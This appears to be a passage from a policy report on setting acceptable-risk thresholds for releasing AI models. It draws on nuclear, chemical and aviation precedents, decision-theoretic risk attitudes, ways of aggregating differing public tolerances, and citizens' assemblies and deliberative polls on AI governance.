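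Whether the medical model passes Hansson's rule depends on who gets the medicines. Each person on Earth has an average 1 in 8,000 chance of being killed by the catastrophe. If everyone has equal access to the medicines, each person also has about a 1 in 400 chance of being saved by them, so everyone benefits on balance. If only the richest billion people can afford the medicines, the other 7 billion run the same risk without the benefit. The expected numbers of people killed and saved are the same in both cases. A promise to supply the medicines cheaply everywhere could therefore make the release acceptable under the rule without making the model any safer.

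Kristin Shrader-Frechette, another philosopher, argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that when the facts are uncertain, regulators should worry more about allowing a dangerous technology than about blocking a safe one. Companies usually have more money and information than the people they endanger, so she thought the public needed more protection. Her argument is persuasive when the main harm from a wrong refusal is lost profit. It is weaker in the medical case, where a wrong refusal could lead to 20 million deaths, unless a safer model could produce the same medicines soon afterwards.

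### Leave it to companies and their customers

Another answer is to let developers release what they like and let customers decide what to use. Zubler defends user choice in a review of Breyer's book. Breyer wrote that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do, not how likely the drug is to cause harm. Zubler replies that people have different goals and attitudes to risk, so one instruction from Washington will not suit everyone. Zubler would regulate only where markets and the courts fail.

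This position has advantages for AI. Ana could use an experimental medical chatbot while Carla waited for a safer one, and neither would have to persuade the other. Competition would give companies a reason to serve both. The threat of lawsuits over injuries would encourage developers to take precautions without a regulator having to predict every use.

The approach fails when the harm falls on people who have no part in the bargain. Zubler accepts that it fails for toxic waste, because the victims are too scattered to negotiate with the polluter. The victims of an AI catastrophe would be even more scattered.

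Lawsuits would not solve the problem either, because no company could pay the damages. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as American regulators roughly assume, the expected harm from the medical model is $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so a 1 per cent chance of ruin costs its owners at most $10 billion on average, a thousandth of the expected harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe. That would help only if such accidents happened first and victims could prove how much worse they could have been.

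A developer could also argue that a foreign rival will soon release a similar model. If that were certain, stopping the developer would give up some benefits without removing the danger. But a company that wants to release its own model has a strong incentive to overestimate the chance that a rival will release one.

The promised benefits also need checking. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. In the imaginary case, the 20 million lives are certain if nothing goes wrong, but with a real model Dev could fairly ask for evidence of the benefits.

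### Taking risks for other people

Whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system will be risking other people's lives, and philosophers disagree about how cautious that person should be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report from the research group Rethink Priorities, separates attitudes to risk from beliefs and values. In its example, Nate and Kate both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another, and both expect a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for a table at the one they prefer, while Kate books the other. Since they have the same preferences and expect the same odds, their choices differ only because of their attitudes to risk.

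Attitude to risk in this sense differs from the rates that Ana and Carla use. Carla would object just as much to losing 1 million lives for certain as to a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 million, because the expected deaths are the same. Someone like Kate might find the gamble much worse.

Lara Buchak argued in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) that a person choosing for someone else, without knowing their attitude to risk, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. People may take chances with their own lives, but they need a better justification for taking chances with other people's. Her theory represents caution by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two possible outcomes:

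value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

*p* is the probability of the best outcome, and *r*(*p*) is the weight the person gives it. A risk-neutral person uses *p* itself, while a cautious person uses something smaller, such as *p*². In the medical case, *p* is 0.99, the best outcome is 20 million lives saved and the worst is 100 million lost. The table gives the value of release in millions of lives, compared with 0 for no release. It also includes a version in which the catastrophe kills a billion people.

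| Deaths in the catastrophe | Neutral: r(p) = p | Cautious: r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| 1 billion | 9.8 | −0.3 |

Squaring *p* roughly doubles the weight of the catastrophe, which stops the release only in the worse version. A person would need to raise *p* to about the 18th power to reject the original version on these grounds. Such a person would rather save 100 people for certain than toss a coin that might save 20 million, which is hard to call reasonable. So Buchak's principle supports great caution about the largest disasters but does not rule out every release with a 1 per cent risk.

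The result also changes if the regulator considers people one at a time. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people and everyone had equal access to the medicines. The release would cut each person's chance of dying from the catastrophe or the diseases the medicines treat from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 780. Even a very cautious person who cared only about surviving should prefer the lower chance. The cautious regulator in the table would therefore block a release that improved everyone's odds. That makes sense only if a billion deaths at once are worse than a billion separate deaths, perhaps because the survivors could lose their hospitals, food supplies and governments. This is plausible, and it is one of the concerns that Slovic said a death count leaves out.

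Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) discusses the risky choices that AI systems make for people after the systems are released. For example, a system might recommend one of two treatments. The first gives a patient five more years for certain, and the second gives an even chance of 12 more years or none. Many patients would choose the first. But the system's designer, looking at 100,000 patients, would expect a total of 500,000 more years from the first treatment and very close to 600,000 from the second. Thoma asks whether the system should act for the individual user or for the people responsible for all its choices together.

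Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "proxy agents", which copy their user's attitude to risk, and "off-the-shelf tools", whose attitude to risk the developer sets or limits. A proxy seems right for the treatment decision, because the patient bears the consequences, but it would be wrong for a system whose user wanted to gamble with other people's safety.

The designer's reason for being bold does not apply to catastrophes, because good and bad results average out over 100,000 separate patients, but one disaster can kill 100 million people at once. The risk also accumulates with each release. If developers released 50 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent.

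### Whose public?

Deferring to "the public" usually means deferring to one country's voters. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly, about 96 million of the 100 million victims would live elsewhere. An American regulator who counted only Americans would expect 40,000 deaths. If a quarter of the lives the medicines saved were American, they would save more than 120 American lives per expected American death, and even Carla would approve the release, though she would refuse it if she counted everyone.

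Some political theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which for a catastrophic risk means the whole world. Critics can reply that no world electorate exists and that a government's first duty is to its own citizens. But a duty to favour citizens when sharing out benefits does not entitle a government to endanger foreigners. Most people would reject a factory that poisoned people across a border, however many jobs it created at home. Excessive American caution could also harm foreigners, as it may have harmed people in poor countries when the United States rejected the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield.

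People not yet born can't vote anywhere. If the catastrophe wiped out humanity, a 1 per cent chance would mean 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, four times the number the medicines would save, so the release would fail a simple count of lives even without including future people. Philosophers dispute whether preventing people from ever existing harms them. Those who count future lives have a strong reason for caution, because extinction would prevent all future people from existing, while a ten-year delay would affect most of them little. Waiting would harm today's patients, who would die before the medicines arrived.

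### If everyone accepted the same estimate

If Ana and Carla agreed on the probability of catastrophe, they would often agree on whether to approve the medical model. With 20 million lives to gain and 100 million to lose, Ana would approve it if the chance of catastrophe were below about 2 per cent, and Carla if it were below about 0.4 per cent. They would disagree only if the chance fell between those two figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put existential risk from AI at 0.12 per cent, below that range, and its concerned group put it at 20 per cent, above it. If estimates for the medical model were that far apart, knowing which forecasters to believe would matter more to Ana and Carla than knowing whose tolerance should count.

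They would still disagree at a 1 per cent risk, but Carla would approve the release if the medicines saved about 51 million lives instead of 20 million. The farmer in Malawi might need only a guarantee of access to the medicines. Eve might accept the 1 per cent risk as long as the safeguards stayed on, but still refuse to let the company control them. A person who thinks nobody may gamble with strangers' lives without their consent would oppose the release even if the risk were one in a million.

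## How can differing tolerances be turned into a deployment threshold?

A regulator needs one rule for AI releases, although people like Ana and Carla want different ones. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compared three ways of solving it. Professional judgment leaves the decision to technical experts. "Bootstrapping" bases the decision on a precedent, such as the risk people already accept from another technology. Formal analysis models the options and calculates which is best.

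They concluded that all three methods involve value judgments. Experts have their own views on how much safety is worth, a precedent reflects the values of whoever set it, and a calculation depends on which consequences the analyst counts. Each method also tends to favour particular interests, so choosing a method is a political decision. They argued that no single number could express a society's acceptable risk, because what is acceptable depends on the alternatives. They recommended using several methods together.

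*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that most regulators have relied on precedent. Many copied the same limit on one person's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A developer who wants a loose limit for AI and a campaigner who wants a strict one could therefore both cite a precedent. The Australians who wanted AI to be as safe as flying were also proposing a precedent.

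### A thousandth of everyday risk

After the accident at Three Mile Island, two official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency did so. In 1980 its advisory committee started by looking at coal power, whose pollution was thought to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that nuclear accidents should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two.

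In 1983 the commission instead adopted a trial policy under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A similar goal covered cancer. The final policy of 1986 kept the 0.1 per cent limit. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit on added risk from reactor accidents was about 1 in 2 million a year.

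The percentage gave engineers something to calculate, but no evidence could show that 0.1 per cent was the right figure rather than 1 per cent. It also limits each person's risk regardless of how many people would die together. Applied to everyone on Earth, a limit of 1 in 2 million would allow AI to kill 4,000 people a year in separate accidents. The same limit would allow a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion.

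### Three bands and extra weights

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three bands, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains for chemical sites. If a risk is intolerable, the company must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If a risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice may be enough. If a risk falls between these two bands, the company must show that it is as low as reasonably practicable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour this test for AI. Bands suit a public that disagrees, because people with different tolerances might accept the same outer limits and argue only about the cases in the middle.

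Regulators have also given some deaths extra weight. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, on the grounds that people would pay more to avoid it. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that a company weighing cost against risk should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

The American committee of 1980 proposed a more exact weighting. It raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. Companies would have had to spend up to $5 million to avert each counted death, or about $20 million per actual death in that example, but only up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer. The committee therefore gave cancer deaths less weight than other deaths, whereas the British regulator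 gave them more. The NRC left the committee's weighting out of the goals it adopted.

The committee's weighting would have a large effect on AI, although the committee called it small. In a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, each death would count as about 40 deaths, so the imaginary medical model, which would save almost 20 lives for each expected death, would fail.

Public opinion gives only limited support for such weights. A 2002 study by Susan Chilton, Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found that British people valued preventing a death on the railways, in a fire or on the roads about equally. People can dread a hazard without wanting to spend much more on each life it threatens.

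### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

An F-N line limits how often (F) accidents that kill N or more people may happen. The limit gets stricter as N grows. If F falls in proportion to N, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* explains that F multiplied by N is then constant along the line. A steeper line expresses extra aversion to large disasters.

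HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It set a limit only for that death toll. Extending the limit in proportion gives 0.01/N a year for accidents that kill N or more people, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues describe works out at 0.001/N², so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare.

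| Deaths | British criterion, extended (chance per year) | Dutch line (chance per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

Nobody could verify the limits in the last row. Even without an accident, it would take about 2.4 trillion years of experience to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 in 800 billion, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old.

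Aviation engineers can justify very small probabilities by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can't easily break modern AI models into parts like this.

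The safety calculation could also be wrong, a problem Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg illustrated in 2010 with particle colliders. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for an AI model's safety contains a basic error, and that if it does, the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. The overall yearly risk is then at least 1 in a million, or 800,000 times the extended British limit, even if the argument itself gives a much smaller figure.

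A defender of these limits could say that they were written for single plants and that a technology used worldwide deserves a larger allowance. If AI were allowed as much risk as 100,000 hazardous sites, the British limit for extinction would become 1 in 8 million a year. The skilled forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4 per cent by 2100 implied about 1 in 19,000 a year, more than 400 times that limit. The Dutch limit, raised by the same factor, would still be far too low for any test to confirm. A limit that no developer can show it has met amounts to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for it openly.

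### When the safer system fails

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Judging two hypothetical systems by the extended British line shows how this can happen.

| Deaths in the accident | System A (chance per year) | System B (chance per year) |
|---|---|---|
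| 10 | 0 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average deaths per year | 0.015 | 0.028 |

System A fails because its chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people is above the limit of 1 in 10,000. System B passes because it reaches the limit at each accident size but never exceeds it. Yet B kills nearly twice as many people on average, and its worst accident is ten times as deadly. This can happen because the limits apply to each accident size separately, without adding up the harm across sizes.

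Evans and Verlander would instead minimise "expected disutility". An analyst scores how bad each possible accident would be, multiplies each score by the accident's probability and adds up the results. The scores can still give extra weight to large disasters, but the analyst has to state how much. This method is better for comparing options, but an F-N line is easier to check and prevents a company from using many small safety improvements to justify the risk of a rare disaster.

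Failing to add up risks would be especially dangerous with AI, because each release adds risk. The American space industry faced a smaller version of this problem. Koessler and colleagues report that rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, until the regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator could similarly set one yearly limit for all releases and divide it among developers.

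### The case for and against risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator limits the chance of a successful AI-assisted biological attack to 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one and 1 in 100 of them to get past the model's safeguards. The model may raise the chance that a group with this access succeeds by no more than 1 in 1,000, because 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 is 1 in 10,000. The developer would look for a test result that corresponds to this increase and make it the capability threshold. If ten times as many groups tried, the allowed increase would be a tenth as large.

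A main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm itself. Limits based on test scores can treat a harmless ability as dangerous, or be unintentionally stricter about hacking than about biology. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Developers can then find cheaper ways to meet the threshold, instead of being required to use particular safeguards that may soon be out of date.

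The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past accidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded one could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

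Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose a system in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a limit before certifying a release. They found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with guarantees that certain events can't happen. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI that engineers can prove is safe.

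### How much is safety worth?

Formal analysis produces a very different answer from F-N lines. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates what share of income a society should spend on reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. People in the model give up some consumption now for a better chance of living longer. They should keep spending until one more dollar buys a dollar's worth of extra safety, which happens when

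s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income spent, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. *V* is about 180 at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. If *η* is 0.01 and *δ* is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

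Jones's fuller version assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years and that no amount of money could remove half of it. It also assumes that spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

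The remaining 0.67 per cent risk is acceptable in the sense that it comes with the best option in the model, but it is more than 500 million times the extended British limit. One reason for the gap is that Jones assumes someone will develop AI, so society can only pay to make it safer, whereas a regulator can refuse to license a chemical plant. The model also depends on how much spending on safety reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. And it represents everyone by one typical person, so it cannot include the disagreement between Ana and Carla.

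### Five groups, one limit

A regulator could ask people how much risk they would accept and combine the answers. Suppose five equal-sized groups have the same information about a model's benefits. Each group states the highest yearly chance of a disaster killing a million people that it would accept, and the most deaths a year it would accept from everyday errors such as bad medical advice.

| Group | Highest acceptable chance of a disaster | Most acceptable everyday deaths |
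|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |

A developer wants to release a model with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Whether the model passes depends on how the regulator combines the limits in the first column.

| Rule | Limit | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the chances | 1 in 450 | Yes |
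| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Average of the "one in" numbers | 1 in 2 million | No |
| Most cautious group | 1 in 10 million | No |

Averaging the five groups' answers as chances gives the most influence to the boldest group, while averaging the same answers as "one in" numbers gives it to the most cautious. A group can also shift an average by exaggerating. If group 1 claimed to accept a 1 in 10 chance, the average chance would rise to about 1 in 50, but the median would stay the same.

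If the most cautious group sets the limit, a fifth of the population can overrule everyone else, and asking more groups can only make the limit stricter. Using the median tolerance avoids both problems, but it exposes group 4 to up to ten times the risk it would accept, and group 5 to up to 1,000 times. The median is still the best default of these rules, because no group can move it by exaggerating and at least half the population accepts any risk that meets it.

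A regulator that sets a separate limit for each type of harm could approve a release that most groups would reject. The median limits are a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and 50 everyday deaths a year. If the model would also cause 40 everyday deaths a year, it meets both. But groups 1 and 2 would reject it because of the everyday deaths, and groups 4 and 5 because of the chance of disaster. Only group 3 would accept it. The regulator should therefore also ask people whether they would accept the release as a whole.

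None of these rules works if people's answers reflect more than their risk tolerance. Someone may state a low limit because they see little use in AI, as Dev does. It would be better to ask how much benefit people require for each expected death, and to settle the size of the risk and the benefit separately. Among the original five people, the median requirement is ten lives saved per expected death, which is Ana's figure, although the other four oppose the release.

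### Dread, consent and reversibility

A regulator could account for dread by naming the features of a release that call for more caution. This would be clearer than making the limit stricter in proportion to how frightened people are, because developers would know what they have to change. Tying the limit to fear could also count the likelihood of a disaster twice, because people may dread AI partly because they think a disaster is likely, and the risk estimate already includes that likelihood.

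The feature used for dread could be the size of the worst accident. A model that could kill more than 1,000 people at once might need to meet a separate limit, however much everyday convenience it offered.

To account for consent, the rule could distinguish users who know the risk from bystanders. HSE already makes a similar distinction, tolerating a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers but only 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. Since bystanders to an AI catastrophe can't opt out, the rule could also require the developer to make the benefits available to them, as Hansson's principle suggests.

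Reversibility affects how long people are exposed to a danger. Suppose a developer can withdraw a hosted model within a month of discovering that it is dangerous, but people would keep using downloaded copies for five years. A downloadable release would expose people for 60 times as long, so its monthly risk would have to be 60 times lower to keep the total risk the same. Koessler and colleagues similarly favour a larger safety margin for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse.

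### The cost of waiting

A strict threshold can lead to more deaths by delaying a useful model. Suppose a model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but could cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If its release were delayed six months to improve its safeguards, 5,000 people would die whom the model would have saved. If every death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. At Ana's rate, a reduction of 1 in 200,000 would be enough, and at Carla's, 1 in a million.

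Britain's bands could accommodate this. Above the upper limit, the developer would have to wait, whatever the benefits. In the middle band, it could release the model once the losses from further delay became grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. Ana's and Carla's rates are two possible definitions of "grossly". The regulator would still have to consider benefits when choosing the upper limit. Otherwise it might set the limit so low that useful models could never reach the middle band.

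### When the estimate is too uncertain

The hardest problem is that estimates of AI risk may be too uncertain to compare with any limit. If the limit were 1 per cent, a regulator could average the sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent, giving more weight to the group it trusted more. The American committee of 1980 applied its limits to averages of this kind. But the high estimate dominates the average, so even a regulator who was 95 per cent confident in the sceptics would get 1.1 per cent, which is over the limit.

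Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, instead of precise figures. This is more honest, but if a band includes the limit, the regulator still can't decide whether to allow deployment.

Another option is to make everyone calculate risk the same way. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes how different models produced different risk levels for the same type of industrial plant. The Dutch authorities responded by standardising the calculation, because they thought comparable results were more important than results that were correct in absolute terms. A standard method for AI would show whether one release was riskier than another. But if the method underestimated risk by a factor of 100, every release could meet the limit and still be far too dangerous.

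Regulators can also set a limit on an earlier step towards harm, where the risk is easier to measure. The NRC proposed in 1982 that the chance of a large core melt should normally stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, because estimates of what would happen after a melt were especially uncertain. An AI regulator could limit how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed. If about 30,000 test attempts all failed, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was below 1 in 10,000. But real attackers invent new methods, so their success rate could be higher.

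If the estimate is still uncertain, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, governments usually define the acceptable risk and companies must show that their products meet it. With estimates between 0.12 and 20 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent, AI developers could not show that the risk was below the limit, so this rule would block the release. If the regulator instead had to show that the risk was above the limit, the release would go ahead. Lowering the limit to 0.5 per cent would change neither result.

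## How can the public take part in setting and enforcing limits?

Someone has to decide what the limit is, how to combine people's risk tolerances, and who carries the burden of proof. Few experts want AI companies to decide these things alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how much they agreed with various statements. The table shows their average answers about who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

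| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts were less supportive of advice from the general public (0.66) than from academics (1.43), AI companies (1.12) or the people most affected (1.04). Some warned that the public often lacks technical knowledge. That lack is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an accident is, but a weaker one for not asking how much risk it would accept.

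Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about red lines set by a third party that, if crossed, would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that these red lines would effectively reduce the risk. The question covered only their effectiveness, not who has the right to set them. The survey also assumed competent regulators, and only 8 per cent of the experts worked in industry.

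In their pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, companies and governments both called for trusted outsiders to help define risk thresholds, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Yet nearly all the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for seeking such help.

### Five ways of involving the public

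Representative surveys are quick and show what a whole population thinks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californians and found support for government, industry, universities and civil society developing safety guardrails together, with only a small partisan divide. But Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Respondents answer alone, usually within minutes, and can't ask about the downsides of a ban or the alternatives to it.

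Open consultations let people raise problems that the organisers missed, but they can't show how common a view is. Schuett and colleagues used one alongside their expert survey, and it drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the survey. Britain's "GM Nation?" debate drew far more people, but its results exaggerated how many opposed genetically modified crops. Consultations may also have no effect on decisions. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract participants without giving them any real influence.

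In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. The members question experts, discuss the issue and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers survey each participant's opinions before and after the discussion instead of asking for a joint recommendation.

A small assembly can give a fair idea of the typical person's risk tolerance. Suppose a population is divided into five equal groups, from most to least cautious. If 100 people were chosen at random, their median limit would fall within the middle group's range about 95 per cent of the time. With 25 people, the figure would be only about 70 per cent.

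In practice, assemblies are not fully random samples because most people decline to take part. For a deliberative poll on chatbots that Meta commissioned in 2023, a polling firm interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, and 1,545 took part (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The researchers adjusted the results for age, sex and education, but they could not adjust for everything that makes someone willing to spend a weekend in such a discussion.

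Governments can also give members of the public a permanent role in a regulator. Starting in 2002, NICE, which decides which treatments Britain's health service should fund, consulted a council of 30 citizens on value judgments such as how much a patient's age should matter. Specialists still estimated how well the treatments worked. A permanent group can learn the subject and check whether officials followed its advice, but it may come to think like the officials. If a committee has only one or two public members, the specialists can easily outvote them, and a minister with the power to dismiss the committee can remove them.

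Legislatures can make a limit binding, and voters can remove the legislators who set it. But legislatures often leave the hardest choice to someone else, as the EU did when it required "acceptable" risk without giving a figure. A legislature could instead set the maximum yearly risk, or the benefit required for each expected death, and leave a regulator to estimate whether a model complies. Elections would still give voters little control over that choice while so few of them treat AI as a priority.

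### Alternating analysis and deliberation

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed combining expert analysis with public deliberation. Agencies often had experts assess a risk first and then tried to explain the result to the public. The council argued that this could fail because the experts might have analysed the wrong problem. It wanted the people affected to help decide what the experts should study, and both groups to keep exchanging questions and results until the agency could make a decision.

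An assembly considering an AI release might begin by listing what it wants to know. Eve would ask what happens if the company drops its safeguards, and Dev would ask for evidence of the benefits. Analysts would estimate both. The assembly might then ask about waiting three months, an option the company had not offered, and the analysts would estimate the risk and the benefits lost by waiting. Members would say how much benefit they required for each expected death only after seeing these estimates.

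Deliberative polls include part of this process. Chang and colleagues describe small groups that agreed on questions and put them to panels of competing experts. But the experts answered from what they already knew, so participants could not commission a new analysis and return to it later. The council's method takes longer. It also does not guarantee agreement, so an official or a legislature still has to make the decision.

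### What organisers have tried with AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a June 2023 exercise whose results OpenAI had agreed to consider. In it, 1,000 Americans finished a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure as AI is made safe, and chose between pairs of answers. Of the 136 answers, the organisers wrote 92 and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The top answer was a warning against relying too much on something people don't understand. Answers about oversight, public understanding and governance generally ranked above those about any particular danger, which suggests that Eve's concerns are common.

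Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. The company agreed that overreliance needed better tests and listed related work it was already doing, but did not commit to changing a product or delaying a release. The exercise couldn't have given OpenAI a risk limit, because choosing between two worries doesn't show how much benefit someone would give up to reduce either one.

In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) report a June 2025 survey of 488 Germans. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord use AI for legal advice, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. They listed the risks and benefits, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation.

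Participants rated AI mediation and AI legal advice similarly, although EU law treats only mediation as high-risk. They may have seen little difference between the two uses, or they may have answered similarly because they rated both after reading one story about a rental dispute. Individual ratings also varied widely around the averages. People who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept its risks, but whether they thought German courts were fair made no clear difference.

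The written answers would be more useful to a regulator. For legal advice, participants named 17 kinds of risk and eight kinds of benefit. Errors were the most common worry, but some people expected a surge in lawsuits, or thought users would get bad advice by telling the AI only their side. A test of the model's legal knowledge could miss both problems. Some participants would accept the technology only if lawyers supervised it, a condition they could not express on the rating scale.

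Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined a deliberative poll about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in November 2025. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if, for example, the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* repeats these findings but names no product that the company changed because of them.

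Public deliberation seems to have had no more effect on the law in Colorado. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the state's AI law, which covered automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and health care (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). That month the governor also set up a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts, which met behind closed doors and unanimously agreed on a new plan in March (Clark Hill, *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*, 2026). In May, weeks before the law would have taken effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one focused on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

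Private talks may have helped the working group's members compromise. But nobody had promised the participants in the public poll that lawmakers would answer them. A government that convenes an assembly could commit in advance to either accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

### Does deliberation bring people together?

In Meta's 2023 poll, the views of people who had used chatbots and people who had not generally moved closer together. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain, and by 4 to 5 percentage points in the United States, Germany and Brazil. In the United States and Spain, participants also became more critical in one respect, with agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their data rising by more than 11 points.

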